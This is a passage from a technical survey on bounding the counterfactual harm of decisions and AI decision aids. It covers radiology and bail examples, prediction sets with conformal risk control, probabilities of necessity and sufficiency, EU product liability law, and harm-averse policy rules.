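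Counterfactual correctness can fail if doctors act against the model's advice. It also fails in Chen, Lin and Huang's example, where a doctor stops ordering tests after an AI correctly rules out severe illness, and the mildly ill patients do worse than they would have with no prediction.

### The radiology example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with models that suggest diagnoses to radiologists. A trial has tested three models, and a hospital wants to evaluate a fourth. For a certain kind of chest X-ray, model 1 suggests bronchitis and the other three suggest pneumonia. The models also differ in precision, or how often their diagnoses are right for patients of this kind. The survival rates in this table are illustrative.

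| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 10% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Suggested diagnosis | bronchitis | pneumonia | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| Survival if the patient has pneumonia | 80% | 90% | 92% | **80% to 90%** |
| Survival if the patient has bronchitis | 96% | 91% | 89% | **91% to 96%** |

If the patient has pneumonia, the new model is right. Models 2 and 3 make the same correct suggestion and radiologists trust them more, so patients should do no better with the new model than with either of them. Model 2 is closer to the new model in precision and gives the tighter upper bound, 90%. No model in the trial with lower precision than the new model suggested pneumonia, so the lower bound has to come from counterfactual correctness. Model 1 was wrong, so patients should do at least as well with the new model as they did with model 1, which gives a lower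 bound of 80%.

If the patient has bronchitis, the new model is wrong, and models 1 and 2 switch roles. Radiologists are less likely to accept the new model's mistake than they were to accept model 2's, so at least 91% of patients should survive. Model 1 was right, so its 96% survival rate is the upper bound.

The last step is to average over patients. If 80% of patients with this kind of X-ray have pneumonia and 20% have bronchitis, survival with the new model is between 82.2% and 91.2%. Chen and Oberst's method would give 0% to 90.2%, because no trialed model with lower precision made the same suggestion. If the new model instead made the neutral prediction, leaving the case to the radiologist, the control arm would give the survival rate directly.

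Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their bounds are the tightest possible. If two models in the trial were both wrong about a patient, that patient should do at least as well with a correct model as with the better of the two. But a trial records each patient's outcome with only one model, so the method has to use the model with the better average outcome.

### A bound on an average

The interval from 82.2% to 91.2% bounds average survival, and an average does not determine $P(H)$. This is easy to miss because counterfactual correctness is an assumption about individuals, and it implies that switching models cannot harm a patient if the new model is right about them and the old one was wrong. But using this assumption to count the people harmed would be circular, as it is with monotonicity.

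The tests can't confirm the claim about individuals either, because they only compare averages. Suppose a correct diagnosis leads doctors to give a drug that saves 15% of patients and kills 5%. Average survival rises by 10 percentage points, so the data pass the test, although the assumption is false for the 5% the drug kills. The bounds on average survival still hold, because Zhang and colleagues' proof only requires the inequalities to hold on average among patients with the same recorded characteristics and true label.

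### The bail simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with the characteristics and risk scores of the 1,891 arrestees in the Dane County trial. They simulated judges who see an alert for high-risk people and are more likely to set bail when the alert comes from a more precise model. The outcome was a score from 0 to 1 that was higher if the person appeared in court and slightly lower if the judge set bail.

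| New model | Width of Chen and Oberst's bounds | Zhang and colleagues' bounds | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower alert cutoff, after a trial | 0.70 | 0.43 to 0.76 | 0.73 |
| New scoring formula, after a trial | 0.36 | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.73 |
| First alerts, high cutoff, no trial | 0.28 | 0.62 to 0.76 | 0.70 |
| First alerts, low cutoff, no trial | 0.80 | 0.35 to 0.80 | 0.70 |
| First alerts, high cutoff, no trial, some labels missing | 0.28 | 0.59 to 0.79 | 0.70 |

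In the first row, the old model raised alerts for 28% of people and the new one for 80%, so the trial had no data on most of the new alerts. Using counterfactual correctness more than halved the width of the bounds. Giving Chen and Oberst's method separate performance figures for each age group did not narrow its bounds, so the gain came from knowing which alerts were right.

The rows without a trial treat pre-AI records as a control arm in which every prediction was neutral. This is convenient for a hospital or court that has never run a trial, but the bounds get wide if the new model raises many alerts.

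All of the bounds contained the true value, but the simulated judges trusted precise models more, as the method assumes. The simulation therefore shows how narrow the bounds can be, not whether real judges meet the assumptions. Even the improved interval in the first row covers a third of the scale, so it would settle a choice between two models only if they differed a lot.

Bail is also a hard case for the method because of selective labels. The true label is whether a person would miss court if released. Zhang and colleagues treated it as known for everyone in the first four rows. In the last row, they hid it for people given bail, and the interval's width grew from 0.14 to 0.20. The interval still contained the true value, but their proof doesn't cover this case, because it allows labels to be missing only for reasons unrelated to the label and the outcome, after accounting for recorded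 characteristics. The method fits diagnosis better, because doctors can often establish later what each patient had.

### Tools that narrow a person's options

Researchers can estimate harm itself before anyone uses a tool if the tool gives the user a short list of answers, called a prediction set, and requires the user to choose from it. A dermatologist, for example, might see four possible skin conditions instead of forty. The list contains the answer that a classifier rates most probable, plus every other answer whose probability is above a cutoff, so a lower cutoff gives a longer list.

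Tools that limit users to a list of possible answers can make people more accurate on average, but a user who would have found the right answer alone can't choose it if it is not on the list. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) say that such a tool causes harm when a user who would have been right alone is wrong with it. The default action is working alone, and the outcome is whether the answer is right, not what happens to a patient afterward.

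Straitouri and colleagues start with answers people gave alone and ask how those people would have done with the tool. Richens and colleagues' definition would reverse the comparison, starting with answers people give with the tool and estimating how they would have done alone. Both approaches give the same average, $P(H)$, but Straitouri and colleagues' approach needs no data from people using the tool, so nobody has to be harmed to measure $P(H)$.

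Suppose people answer 100 questions alone, and we then check which correct answers would have been on the tool's list.

| | Correct answer on the list | Correct answer missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Right alone** | 76 | 1 |
| **Wrong alone** | 19 | 4 |

The tool necessarily harms the one person who was right without it and whose answer is missing from the list. Nobody can pick an answer that is not on the list, so this minimum of 1% holds however people behave. The tool may also harm some of the other 76, for example if a shorter list makes them second-guess themselves.

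Straitouri and colleagues offer two assumptions, one of which is counterfactual monotonicity. It holds that anyone who picks the right answer from a longer list would also pick it from a shorter one that still contains it. Working alone is the same as having the full list, so under this assumption the tool harms none of the 76, and $P(H)$ is exactly 1%. No experiment can verify this assumption, because nobody can answer the same question for the first time with both lists.

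The weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, is only that shortening the list does not lower the *rate* of right answers, as long as the correct one stays on it. Researchers can test this by giving different people lists of different lengths. Of the 95 people whose correct answer is on the list, 19 were wrong alone, so at most 19 would be wrong with the tool. In the worst case, all 19 would be people who had been right alone. Under this assumption, $P(H)$ is therefore between 1% and 20%. Straitouri and colleagues found that the gap between the two bounds is often large in practice.

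### Keeping harm below a limit

A hospital could decide that the tool may harm at most a share $\alpha$ of cases. Straitouri and colleagues choose the cutoff with a method called conformal risk control. They take $n$ cases that people answered alone and, for each possible cutoff, count the cases, $k$, in which the person was right but the correct answer would be missing from the list. A cutoff is acceptable if

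$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra 1 treats the next case as if it were harmful, which allows for sampling error. With 1,000 cases and a limit of 1%, an acceptable cutoff can lose at most nine right answers. With fewer than 99 cases, no cutoff meets the limit, so the only safe choice is to show every option.

Under counterfactual monotonicity, this keeps $P(H)$ below the limit on average over new cases and over the random choice of the $n$ cases. The guarantee does not hold for each group separately, and Straitouri and colleagues warn that some demographic groups could be harmed more than others. It also requires new cases and users to resemble the old ones.

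Under the weaker assumption, the method also has to limit the share of people who answered wrong on their own and whose correct answer is on the list. Longer lists reduce the first kind of case but increase the second, so there may be no cutoff that satisfies both limits. In the example with 100 questions, the second share is already 19%, so this cutoff could not meet a limit of 5% even if the true harm were only 1%.

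### Accuracy against harm in two studies

Straitouri and colleagues applied the method to two datasets in which people identified objects in blurry images, with 16 possible answers. In the first, 145 people working alone gave 32,431 answers. The researchers built tools from five classifiers and used a statistical model of people's choices to predict how accurate people would be with each tool. In the second, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers while using lists from one classifier, so the researchers could measure their accuracy with the tool directly.

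Every cutoff that shortened the lists caused some harm. The method usually picked cutoffs that kept harm below the limit, but because it relied on small samples, it often rejected others that would also have kept harm below the limit.

There was also a trade-off between harm and accuracy. The cutoffs that made people most accurate exceeded the 1% harm limit. Shorter lists prevent many of people's own mistakes, but they also remove more right answers that people would have found. The pattern was similar for all five classifiers, whose own accuracy ranged from 69% to 85%, compared with 77% for people alone. Real choices in the second dataset confirmed the pattern, although the statistical model's predictions of accuracy were somewhat off.

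These harm figures assume counterfactual monotonicity, so they are minimums if shorter lists also confuse people. Both datasets use the same set of images. The method also counts every wrong answer as equally bad, although in medicine, mistaking a melanoma for a mole is far worse than the reverse.

### Letting the person go first

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order. The person proposes a list of plausible answers, and the AI then removes some and adds others. The user of the method sets two limits: how often the AI may remove the right answer when the person listed it, and how often it may fail to add the right answer when the person missed it. If a doctor lists the right diagnosis 80% of the time and the first limit is 5%, the AI removes it in at most 4% of all cases.

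This avoids the missing-outcome problem without assuming monotonicity. The person commits to a list before the AI changes it, so once the right answer is known, we can check whether each list contained it. Noorani and colleagues prove that the shortest lists that meet both limits use two probability cutoffs, one for answers the person proposed and one for the rest. They also give a version that adjusts the cutoffs after each case, because people may change what they propose as they get used to the AI.

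However, the guarantee covers the final list, not the decision someone makes after reading it. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the link between guarantees about lists and the goals of decision-makers is unclear. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) provides some evidence that the limits affect people's own judgments. In a crowdsourcing experiment, participants kept a list of three candidate answers and dropped the right one less often when the AI's harm limit was 5% than when it was 30%. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) extends similar tools to tasks with many steps, where the AI narrows the available actions at each step. In these tasks, an early choice affects which choices a person faces later, so checking whether each answer was right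 is not enough to measure harm.

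## Judging afterwards whether a decision caused a bad outcome

A doctor deciding whether to follow an AI's recommendation may want to know how likely it is to harm the patient, which $P(H)$ measures. If the patient gets the recommended treatment and dies, her family will want to know whether she would have lived without it. $P(H)$ is the wrong number for this because it is a share of all patients, and we now know that she is one of the treated patients who died.

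### Necessity and sufficiency

Tian and Pearl define two probabilities for single cases. The probability of necessity, PN, concerns people who got the treatment and had a certain outcome. It is the share of them who would not have had that outcome without the treatment. The probability of sufficiency, PS, concerns people who went without the treatment and did not have the outcome. It is the share of them who would have had it with the treatment. For a bad outcome,

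$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y(0)=1 \mid \text{treated},\ Y(1)=0\big), \qquad \text{PS} = P\big(Y(1)=0 \mid \text{untreated},\ Y(0)=1\big).$$

The family needs PN, but Mr. B needs PS because he has survived without a drug and is thinking of starting it. His risk of 0.2% to 3.1% is a PS.

Swapping the two actions turns one probability into the other. If a doctor withholds a treatment and the patient dies, the chance that the treatment would have saved her is both the treatment's PS for survival and the PN of withholding it for her death.

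Everyone the treatment would harm either took it and did badly or went without it and did well. If $T_-$ and $U_+$ are the shares of all people in those two groups, then

$$P(H) = T_-\,\text{PN} + U_+\,\text{PS}.$$

### What trials and records can show

A randomized trial assigns treatment by chance, so PN for a bad outcome is $P(H)$ divided by the share of treated people who have a bad outcome. In the trial where 49% of patients survived with the drug and 21% survived without it, $P(H)$ is at most 21%, and 51% of treated patients died. The drug therefore caused at most 41% of the deaths in the treated arm, and possibly none.

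The same trial puts no limit on PN for patients who chose the drug themselves. They may be unusual, and the trial does not show how many there are or how they fared. Records of ordinary practice do not limit PN either, because they never show how the treated patients would have done untreated. Using both sources, Tian and Pearl derive sharp bounds, which for a bad outcome are

$$\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{q-m}{T_-}\Big\} \le \text{PN} \le \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{q-U_+}{T_-}\Big\},$$

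$$\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{m-p}{U_+}\Big\} \le \text{PS} \le \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{1-p-T_-}{U_+}\Big\}.$$

As before, $p$ and $q$ are the trial's success rates with and without the treatment, and $m$ is the overall success rate in the records. Among all people, $q-U_+$ is the share who took the treatment and would have done well without it.

Monotonicity assumes that the treatment never harms anyone, so PN and PS are both zero for a bad outcome. The helpful assumption is the opposite one, that the treatment never saves anyone from the bad outcome. Epidemiologists call this "no prevention", and under it PN and PS equal their lower bounds. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops estimators for both probabilities under monotonicity or a conditional-independence assumption, and warns that both assumptions may fail in practice.

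### Both directions in one example

In Watson and Beckers's invented records, 28% of all patients took the drug and survived, and 42% took it and died. We know from the records and the trial together that 7% of all patients took the drug and would have survived without it, but we don't know whether those patients lived or died.

Some of the treated patients would have survived without the drug. If they all lived, they make up a quarter of the treated survivors, and the drug saved the other three quarters and killed nobody who took it. If they all died, the drug saved every treated survivor but caused one in six of the deaths among treated patients. The same reasoning works for patients who did not take the drug.

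| Patients | What would have happened under the other action | No further assumptions | Drug lowers nobody's chance of survival | Drug harms nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took it, survived | died | 75% to 100% | 75% to 96% | 75% |
| Took it, died | survived | 0% to 17% | 0% to 14% | 0% |
| Went without, died | survived | 44% to 100% | 44% to 78% | 44% |
| Went without, survived | died | 0% to 64% | 0% to 39% | 0% |

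A family has a weak case here for blaming the drug for a death, but a much stronger one for blaming a doctor who withheld it, because the drug would have saved at least 44% of the untreated patients who died.

These figures depend on who actually took the drug. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) contrasts PN with the "probability of causation", which covers everyone who would have the outcome if treated, whether or not they were treated. In this example, the probability of causation for death is between 0% and 31%, while PN is between 0% and 17%. The two are equal when treatment is unrelated to people's potential outcomes, as in a trial.

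The bounds can be much wider in realistic data. In Watson and Beckers's test based on the JOBS II job-search trial, the intervals for PN and PS covered almost the whole range from 0% to 100% without further assumptions. In their test on education and income, the interval for PN was 34 percentage points wide. It narrowed to 7 points when they assumed the true margin on how predictable people are, but an analyst would not know that margin.

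### When harm is rare but most deaths are attributable

A decision can harm very few people and still cause most of the bad outcomes that follow it. Suppose a model sends 10,000 low-risk patients home instead of keeping them in the hospital overnight.

| Number of patients | If sent home | If kept overnight |
|---|---|---|
| 9,978 | live | live |
| 10 | die | live |
| 10 | live | die |
| 2 | die | die |

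Ten patients would die at home without monitoring, and another ten would catch a fatal infection in the hospital. Either policy results in twelve deaths, so the average effect is zero. $P(H)$ is only 0.1%, but PN is 10 out of 12, or 83%. $P(H)$ is low because nearly everyone lives whatever the model decides, but PN covers only the patients who died.

A trial could not reveal this. With 12 deaths per 10,000 patients in each arm, PN could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

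Conversely, $P(H)$ is 21% among the men in Mueller and Pearl's example, but PN for death is zero because all the men the drug would have killed avoided it. PS is 100% because every man who survived without the drug would have died with it.

### Outcomes with more than two levels

When outcomes come in degrees, we have to specify which outcomes count as alternatives to the one that occurred. For a patient left severely disabled, we might ask how likely it is that she would have had a milder disability without the treatment. Zhang, Geng and colleagues define PN for any such set of alternative outcomes and derive sharp bounds on it. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives bounds for related probabilities with more than two treatments.

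With three or more outcome levels, monotonicity does not identify PN in general, because it does not determine how far the treatment moved each person. Zhang, Geng and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the treatment raises nobody's outcome by more than one level. They apply this to a US job-training program, with income divided into none, medium (below \$2,650) and high. They estimate that 89% of trained people with medium incomes would have had no income without the training, and that 83% of trained people with high incomes would have had high incomes anyway.

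The first estimate, 89%, depends heavily on the one-level assumption, which rules out that training took anyone from no income to more than \$2,650. With monotonicity alone, it could be anywhere from 31% to 89%, and with neither assumption it could be any value from 0% to 100%. The 83% estimate needs only monotonicity, which implies that everyone who would have had a high income without training would also have one with it.

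The supposedly separate records also probably contain the trained people from the experiment, each counted twice. The experiment has 45, 32 and 108 trained people at the three levels, and the records have exactly twice as many, 90, 64 and 216. If they are the same people, the experiment's control group already shows how they would have done without training, and the two estimates become 64% and 89%.

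### "More likely than not"

In many civil cases, claimants must show that their claim is more likely true than not. An obvious way to apply this to causation is to require a PN above one half. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required evidence that an exposure more than doubled the risk. If exposure is unrelated to people's potential outcomes, and RR is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it, then

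$$\text{PN} \ge 1 - \frac{1}{\text{RR}}.$$

If a decision doubles the risk, PN is therefore at least one half. PN can also be one half or more when the risk rises by less. If a drug raises the risk of death from 1% to 1.5%, it caused at least a third of the deaths among people who took it, and could have caused all of them. PN is exactly a third only if the drug never prevents a death. In the hospital example, PN is 83% even though sending patients home does not raise the risk.

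The formula can also fail if people choose the exposure themselves. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over Mr. A, who died after choosing to take the same drug that Mr. B is considering. In the trial, 1.6% of people died with the drug and 1.4% without it, which would put PN at 12.5% if the drug never prevented a death. In the survey, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. Those 28 are 1.4% of everyone surveyed, exactly the share who would die if nobody took the drug. So no user would have died without the drug, which means it certainly killed Mr. A.

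A difference of one death in the trial would remove that certainty. If 15 of the 1,000 untreated people had died instead of 14, PN could be anything from 0% to 100%. If 13 had died, the trial and survey results would be inconsistent with each other. A court would need much larger studies before relying on such a result.

Even with perfect data, one objection to treating a PN above one half as proof of causation is that PN depends on which facts about the claimant we include. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that including personal characteristics narrows the bounds. Including them can also change the answer for a particular person. In the earlier trial where a gene variant made the drug dangerous, PN for a treated patient who died is between 33% and 44% for carriers and at most 17% for non-carriers, so a court has to decide whether to order the gene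 test.

Another objection arises if each person's two potential outcomes are separate random draws, as in Watson and Beckers's account of chance. If everyone has a 60% chance of survival and a pill has no effect, a patient who takes the pill and dies would have had a 60% chance of surviving without it, so PN is 60%. It would be absurd to hold the pill's manufacturer liable, so a court that accepts this view of chance needs a further test, such as whether the pill raised the patient's risk.

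A cutoff also treats everyone in a group alike. Suppose a drug never prevents an illness but triples the risk of it. PN is then two thirds for every user who falls ill, so all of them would win their cases, including the third who would have fallen ill anyway. If the drug instead raises the risk by half, PN is one third and they would all lose, even though the drug made a third of them ill. Damages in proportion to PN would be correct in total, but they would underpay the people the drug harmed and compensate people it did not harm.

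PN also relies on the but-for test, so it is zero for the refugees killed by the drone, who would have died anyway.

### What EU product liability law requires

The European Union's revised *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. It covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, explicitly name AI systems and also cover software accessed through the cloud.

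A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The directive gives no numerical threshold. National law sets the standard of proof, which, according to the recitals, often requires "a high degree of probability", so a PN just above one half might not be enough in some countries.

The claimant has to link the damage to the defect, so the natural comparison is with the same product without the defect. A trial that compares doctors with and without an AI tool does not make that comparison. A diagnostic system could also miss a tumor without being defective, if it was as safe as the public was entitled to expect.

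Courts must presume the causal link in two situations, although the defendant can rebut the presumption:

- The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. The recitals tell courts to judge this mainly from similar cases.
- Proving the link would be excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect is a likely cause. In a case about AI, the claimant does not have to explain how the system works inside.

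Damage can be typical of a defect and still have a low PN. If a defective system misses an aggressive cancer, death is a typical result, but most such patients might have died even with a prompt diagnosis. Evidence that they would have could help a defendant rebut the presumption.

A doctor's mistake, such as accepting bad advice, does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. Discrimination or purely financial loss does not trigger liability on its own, so someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm would have to rely on other laws.

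The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while center-right members argued against more regulation.

### Evidence about AI decisions

Watson and Beckers note that such counterfactual reasoning is increasingly common in explainable AI, where researchers ask why a model produced a certain output. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, they can change one input and run it again to see both potential outcomes. After an accident, an investigator can similarly run a corrected version of the model to see whether it would have given different advice. But this does not show whether the doctor would have followed that advice or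 whether the patient would have lived.

The Dane County bail trial allows a rough estimate of PN for a decision that AI advice was meant to improve. We can estimate from the raw counts that about 6% of people were in the "preventable" group, who would commit a new crime only if released, and 23% were in the "risky" group, who would commit one either way. Release was therefore necessary for only about a fifth of the new crimes by released people, if we treat the judge's choices as random and assume that bail never causes a crime.

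## Turning benefit and harm into a decision rule

Someone who has bounds on $P(B)$ and $P(H)$ still has to decide whether to treat. If we follow the average effect, we treat whenever the treatment helps more people than it harms. A more cautious rule gives harm an extra weight, $\lambda$, called harm aversion, and treats only when

$$P(B) > (1+\lambda)\,P(H).$$

At $\lambda = 2$, the treatment has to help more than three people for every one it harms. Since $P(B)$ equals the average effect plus $P(H)$, we can subtract $P(H)$ from both sides:

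$$\text{average effect} > \lambda\,P(H).$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the right side is zero and this becomes the ordinary rule. Richens and colleagues get the same rule by subtracting $\lambda$ times the harm from a person's utility, which also works for outcomes that come in degrees. In their example of two treatments with equal survival rates, any $\lambda$ above zero favors the one that kills nobody. Some statisticians reject the extra weight.

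### How much we need to know about harm

The second form of the rule is more convenient because a trial identifies the average effect, which leaves only $P(H)$ uncertain. Watson and Beckers point out that we don't need the exact value of $P(H)$. We can justify treatment if an upper bound on $P(H)$ is below the average effect divided by $\lambda$, and reject it if a lower bound is at or above that figure.

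In the trial with 49% and 21% survival, the average effect is 28 percentage points. At $\lambda = 2$, treatment is justified if $P(H)$ is below 14%. The bounds in this table were calculated earlier from Watson and Beckers's invented records.

| Data and assumptions | $P(H)$ | Decision at $\lambda = 2$ | Largest $\lambda$ that justifies treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | 0% to 21% | open | 1.33 |
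| Trial and records | 0% to 16% | open | 1.75 |
| Both, with stochastic monotonicity | 0% to 11.5% | treat | 2.44 |
| Both, with monotonicity | 0% | treat | no limit |

The last column is 28 divided by the upper bound on harm. With the trial alone, we can treat if we would accept one person harmed for every 2.33 helped, but not if we require at least three helped for each person harmed.

Stochastic monotonicity settles the decision at $\lambda = 2$ if each patient's two outcomes are separate random draws. Without that assumption, the upper bound returns to 16% and the decision is again unsettled. Watson and Beckers add that $\lambda = 2$ is a demanding standard here, since people chose that value with fixed response types in mind, whereas $P(H)$ now includes harm from bad luck.

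Under stochastic monotonicity, a trial can sometimes be enough to decide whether to treat, without any records. Watson and Beckers prove that treatment is justified if the average effect is above $\lambda/(\lambda+4)$. At $\lambda = 2$ this threshold is one third, so the 28-point effect is just below it.

Dawid and Senn used a similar example, with different records, to show that $P(H)$ remains unidentified. From their data, it could be anywhere from 0% to 12%. Watson and Beckers reply that this whole range is below 14%, so the rule favors treatment at $\lambda = 2$ even though the exact value of $P(H)$ is unknown.

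The rule can also reject a treatment that saves many lives. In the earlier population where a gene variant made the drug dangerous, $P(H)$ was at least 15%. A hospital that had to treat everyone or nobody would therefore treat nobody at $\lambda = 2$, although treating everyone would raise survival from 21% to 49%. Testing for the variant and treating only non-carriers would avoid this choice.

### Deciding when the bounds leave the matter open

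For cases where the bounds don't determine the best decision, Ben-Michael and colleagues let the decision-maker assign one value to helping a person, another to harming one, and a cost to treatment. If treatment has no cost, helping a person counts as a gain of 1, and harming one counts as a loss of $1+\lambda$, then the net value of treating a group is its average effect minus $\lambda P(H)$. For the trial with rates of 49% and 21%, the net value at $\lambda = 2$ could range from −14 to +28 points.

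Their approach is to pick the action whose worst case is least bad. But "bad" needs a point of comparison, and they consider three.

| Compared with | Largest loss if we treat | Largest loss if we don't | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating nobody | 14 points | 0 | don't treat |
| Treating everybody | 0 | 28 points | treat |
| The better action, if we knew $P(H)$ | 14 points | 28 points | treat |

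The last row is the minimax regret criterion. Regret is the gap between what we got and what we would have gotten if we had known the true $P(H)$, and we choose the action with the smaller maximum regret.

When harm is weighted more heavily than benefit, comparing treatment with treating nobody gives a strict rule. If the success rates with and without treatment add up to less than 100%, treatment must multiply the success rate by at least $1+\lambda$. Otherwise, it must divide the failure rate by at least $1+\lambda$. In the trial at $\lambda = 2$, survival with the drug would have to reach 63%. When the average effect is positive, minimizing regret instead is equivalent to halving $\lambda$, so survival with the drug would only have to reach 42%, which it does.

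The choice of comparison can therefore matter as much as the choice of $\lambda$. Given the same data and harm aversion, a hospital that considers inaction safe will reject a drug that another hospital would adopt.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied these criteria to the records of the same 5,735 intensive-care patients, some of whom had a pulmonary artery catheter. They estimated that the catheter raised 30-day mortality by 4.5 percentage points on average, but it seemed to help some groups. They first looked for rules under which a patient gets the catheter only if their estimated chance of surviving two months is below a cutoff, with a separate cutoff for patients who have a do-not-resuscitate order.

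With equal weights on benefit and harm, the best rule was to use the catheter only for patients without such an order whose chance of survival was below 50%. As the weight on harm rose toward twice that on benefit, the rule with "never" as its comparison became stricter until no patient would get the catheter. When harm had half the weight of benefit, nearly all patients without an order and most of those with one would get it under the rule with "always" as its comparison. Minimizing regret led to less extreme rules.

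They then fitted small decision trees using ten clinical variables. Trees that assigned the catheter to almost nobody could result in withholding it from as many as 25% of patients whom it would help, while trees that assigned it to almost everybody could result in harm to as many as 30%. These figures are worst cases and depend on unconfoundedness.

### Putting a limit on harm

Some decision-makers may find it easier to set a limit on harm than to choose $\lambda$. In *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) look for the policy with the best average outcome among those whose harm stays under such a limit. Since nobody can measure harm itself, they apply the limit to its upper bound. They use either the ordinary bound or a tighter one that assumes people's two outcomes are not negatively related, given their recorded characteristics.

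They tested the method on data from a program for infants (672 people) and a job-training program (2,570 people). They replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones so that they would know whom each treatment harms. Treating everyone would harm 65 people in the first dataset and 252 in the second, and Li and colleagues set the limit at about a fifth of each number. These are averages over 100 runs:

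| Policy | Infants: net gain in good outcomes | Infants: people harmed (limit 13) | Jobs: net gain in good outcomes | Jobs: people harmed (limit 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on harm | 158 | 19 | 584 | 114 |
| Limit, tighter bound | 84 | 10 | 237 | 43 |
| Limit, ordinary bound | 49 | 6 | 114 | 17 |

Even with the tighter bound, staying under the harm limit reduced the gain by about half in the first dataset and by about 60% in the second. With the ordinary bound, the policies caused less than half of the harm the limit allowed, because they had to meet the limit in a worst case that was far from the truth.

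Li and colleagues also tried an objective that counts only good outcomes among treated people, much as an advertiser might count every sale that follows an ad. Leaving people untreated when they would do well anyway adds nothing to this count, so the objective doesn't favor doing so. Without a limit, optimizing for it harmed 64 of the 65 people in the first dataset who could have been harmed.

### Who should come first

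A limit on harm also changes which groups should get a better treatment first. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) prove in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* that, when outcomes are either good or bad, we should rank groups by their average gain divided by the most harm that switching them could do. We then switch groups in that order until we reach the limit.

Their example has two kinds of people and three treatments, which makes six equal groups. Two of the groups already have the treatment that is best for them. These are the other four:

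| Group | Success rate now | Success rate with best treatment | Gain | Harm at most | Gain divided by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 1, treatment A | 15% | 65% | 50 points | 15% | 3.3 |
| Kind 1, treatment C | 20% | 65% | 45 points | 20% | 2.25 |
| Kind 2, treatment A | 55% | 95% | 40 points | 5% | 8 |
| Kind 2, treatment B | 65% | 95% | 30 points | 5% | 6 |

The two groups at the bottom of the table should be switched first, even though the group at the top has the largest gain. Suppose the switches may harm at most 2.5% of the population. Switching the top group uses up this allowance and raises the overall success rate by 8.3 points. Switching the bottom two groups, which are of kind 2, raises it by 11.7 points and leaves enough of the allowance to switch a third of the top group, for a total gain of 14.4 points.

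The last column is also the largest $\lambda$ at which the bounds justify each switch. Setting a limit on harm therefore indirectly chooses $\lambda$, although the resulting $\lambda$ depends on who is in the population. Scauda and colleagues also show that each group should move straight to its best treatment, since an intermediate step has no advantage.

### A limit that holds in small samples

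All of these methods need estimates of success rates, and if the estimates are wrong, the true harm may exceed the limit. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, offer a guarantee that holds for a randomized trial of any size, however poor the model. It is similar to the method that Straitouri and colleagues use to limit the harm from lists of suggested answers, but it has to work without anyone knowing who was harmed. For a trial that treats half of its participants, the procedure is roughly as follows:

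1. Fit a model to part of the trial data, and use it to rank people by how safe the treatment looks for them.
2. In the rest of the data, mark everyone the treatment could have harmed. These are the treated people who did badly and the untreated people who did well.
3. For each kind of person, keep only the arm that should give the tighter limit on harm.
4. Treat a new person only if very few of the marked people rank as at least as safe.

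The marked people include many whom the treatment would not have harmed, so the procedure is conservative. If the model ranks people badly, fewer people can get the treatment, but the limit still holds. The limit applies to the share of all new people who are both treated and harmed, averaged over possible trials. It applies to each subgroup only if the analyst runs the procedure separately for each one.

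Jin and Egami also ran Li and colleagues' method on simulated populations where people's two outcomes were negatively related, contrary to the method's assumption, and harm went far above the limit.

Their real data came from an experiment in which people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with a GPT model, which either tried to talk them out of the theory or discussed something neutral. Jin and Egami counted an outcome as good if a person's belief afterward was below 50 on the study's scale. They allowed at most 2.5% of people to be harmed, where a person is harmed if they would have ended below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one.

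| Policy for the 667 test participants | Number treated | Good outcomes | Estimated upper bound on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Jin and Egami's method | 605 | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| Treat everybody | 667 | 27.4% | 3.9% |

Jin and Egami write that treating everybody breaks the limit, but 3.9% is an estimate of the most harm it could do, and the true figure could be zero. By these estimates, leaving out 62 people gives up about 13 good outcomes to avoid at most 10 cases of harm. These numbers are rough because the standard errors are about 1 percentage point for harm and 2 points for good outcomes.

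### Scores that data can identify

We need bounds because the $\lambda$ rule scores a decision by two outcomes that nobody can observe together. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, identify exactly which scores avoid this problem. They consider any loss (a number for how bad a decision is for a person) that can depend on all of the person's potential outcomes.

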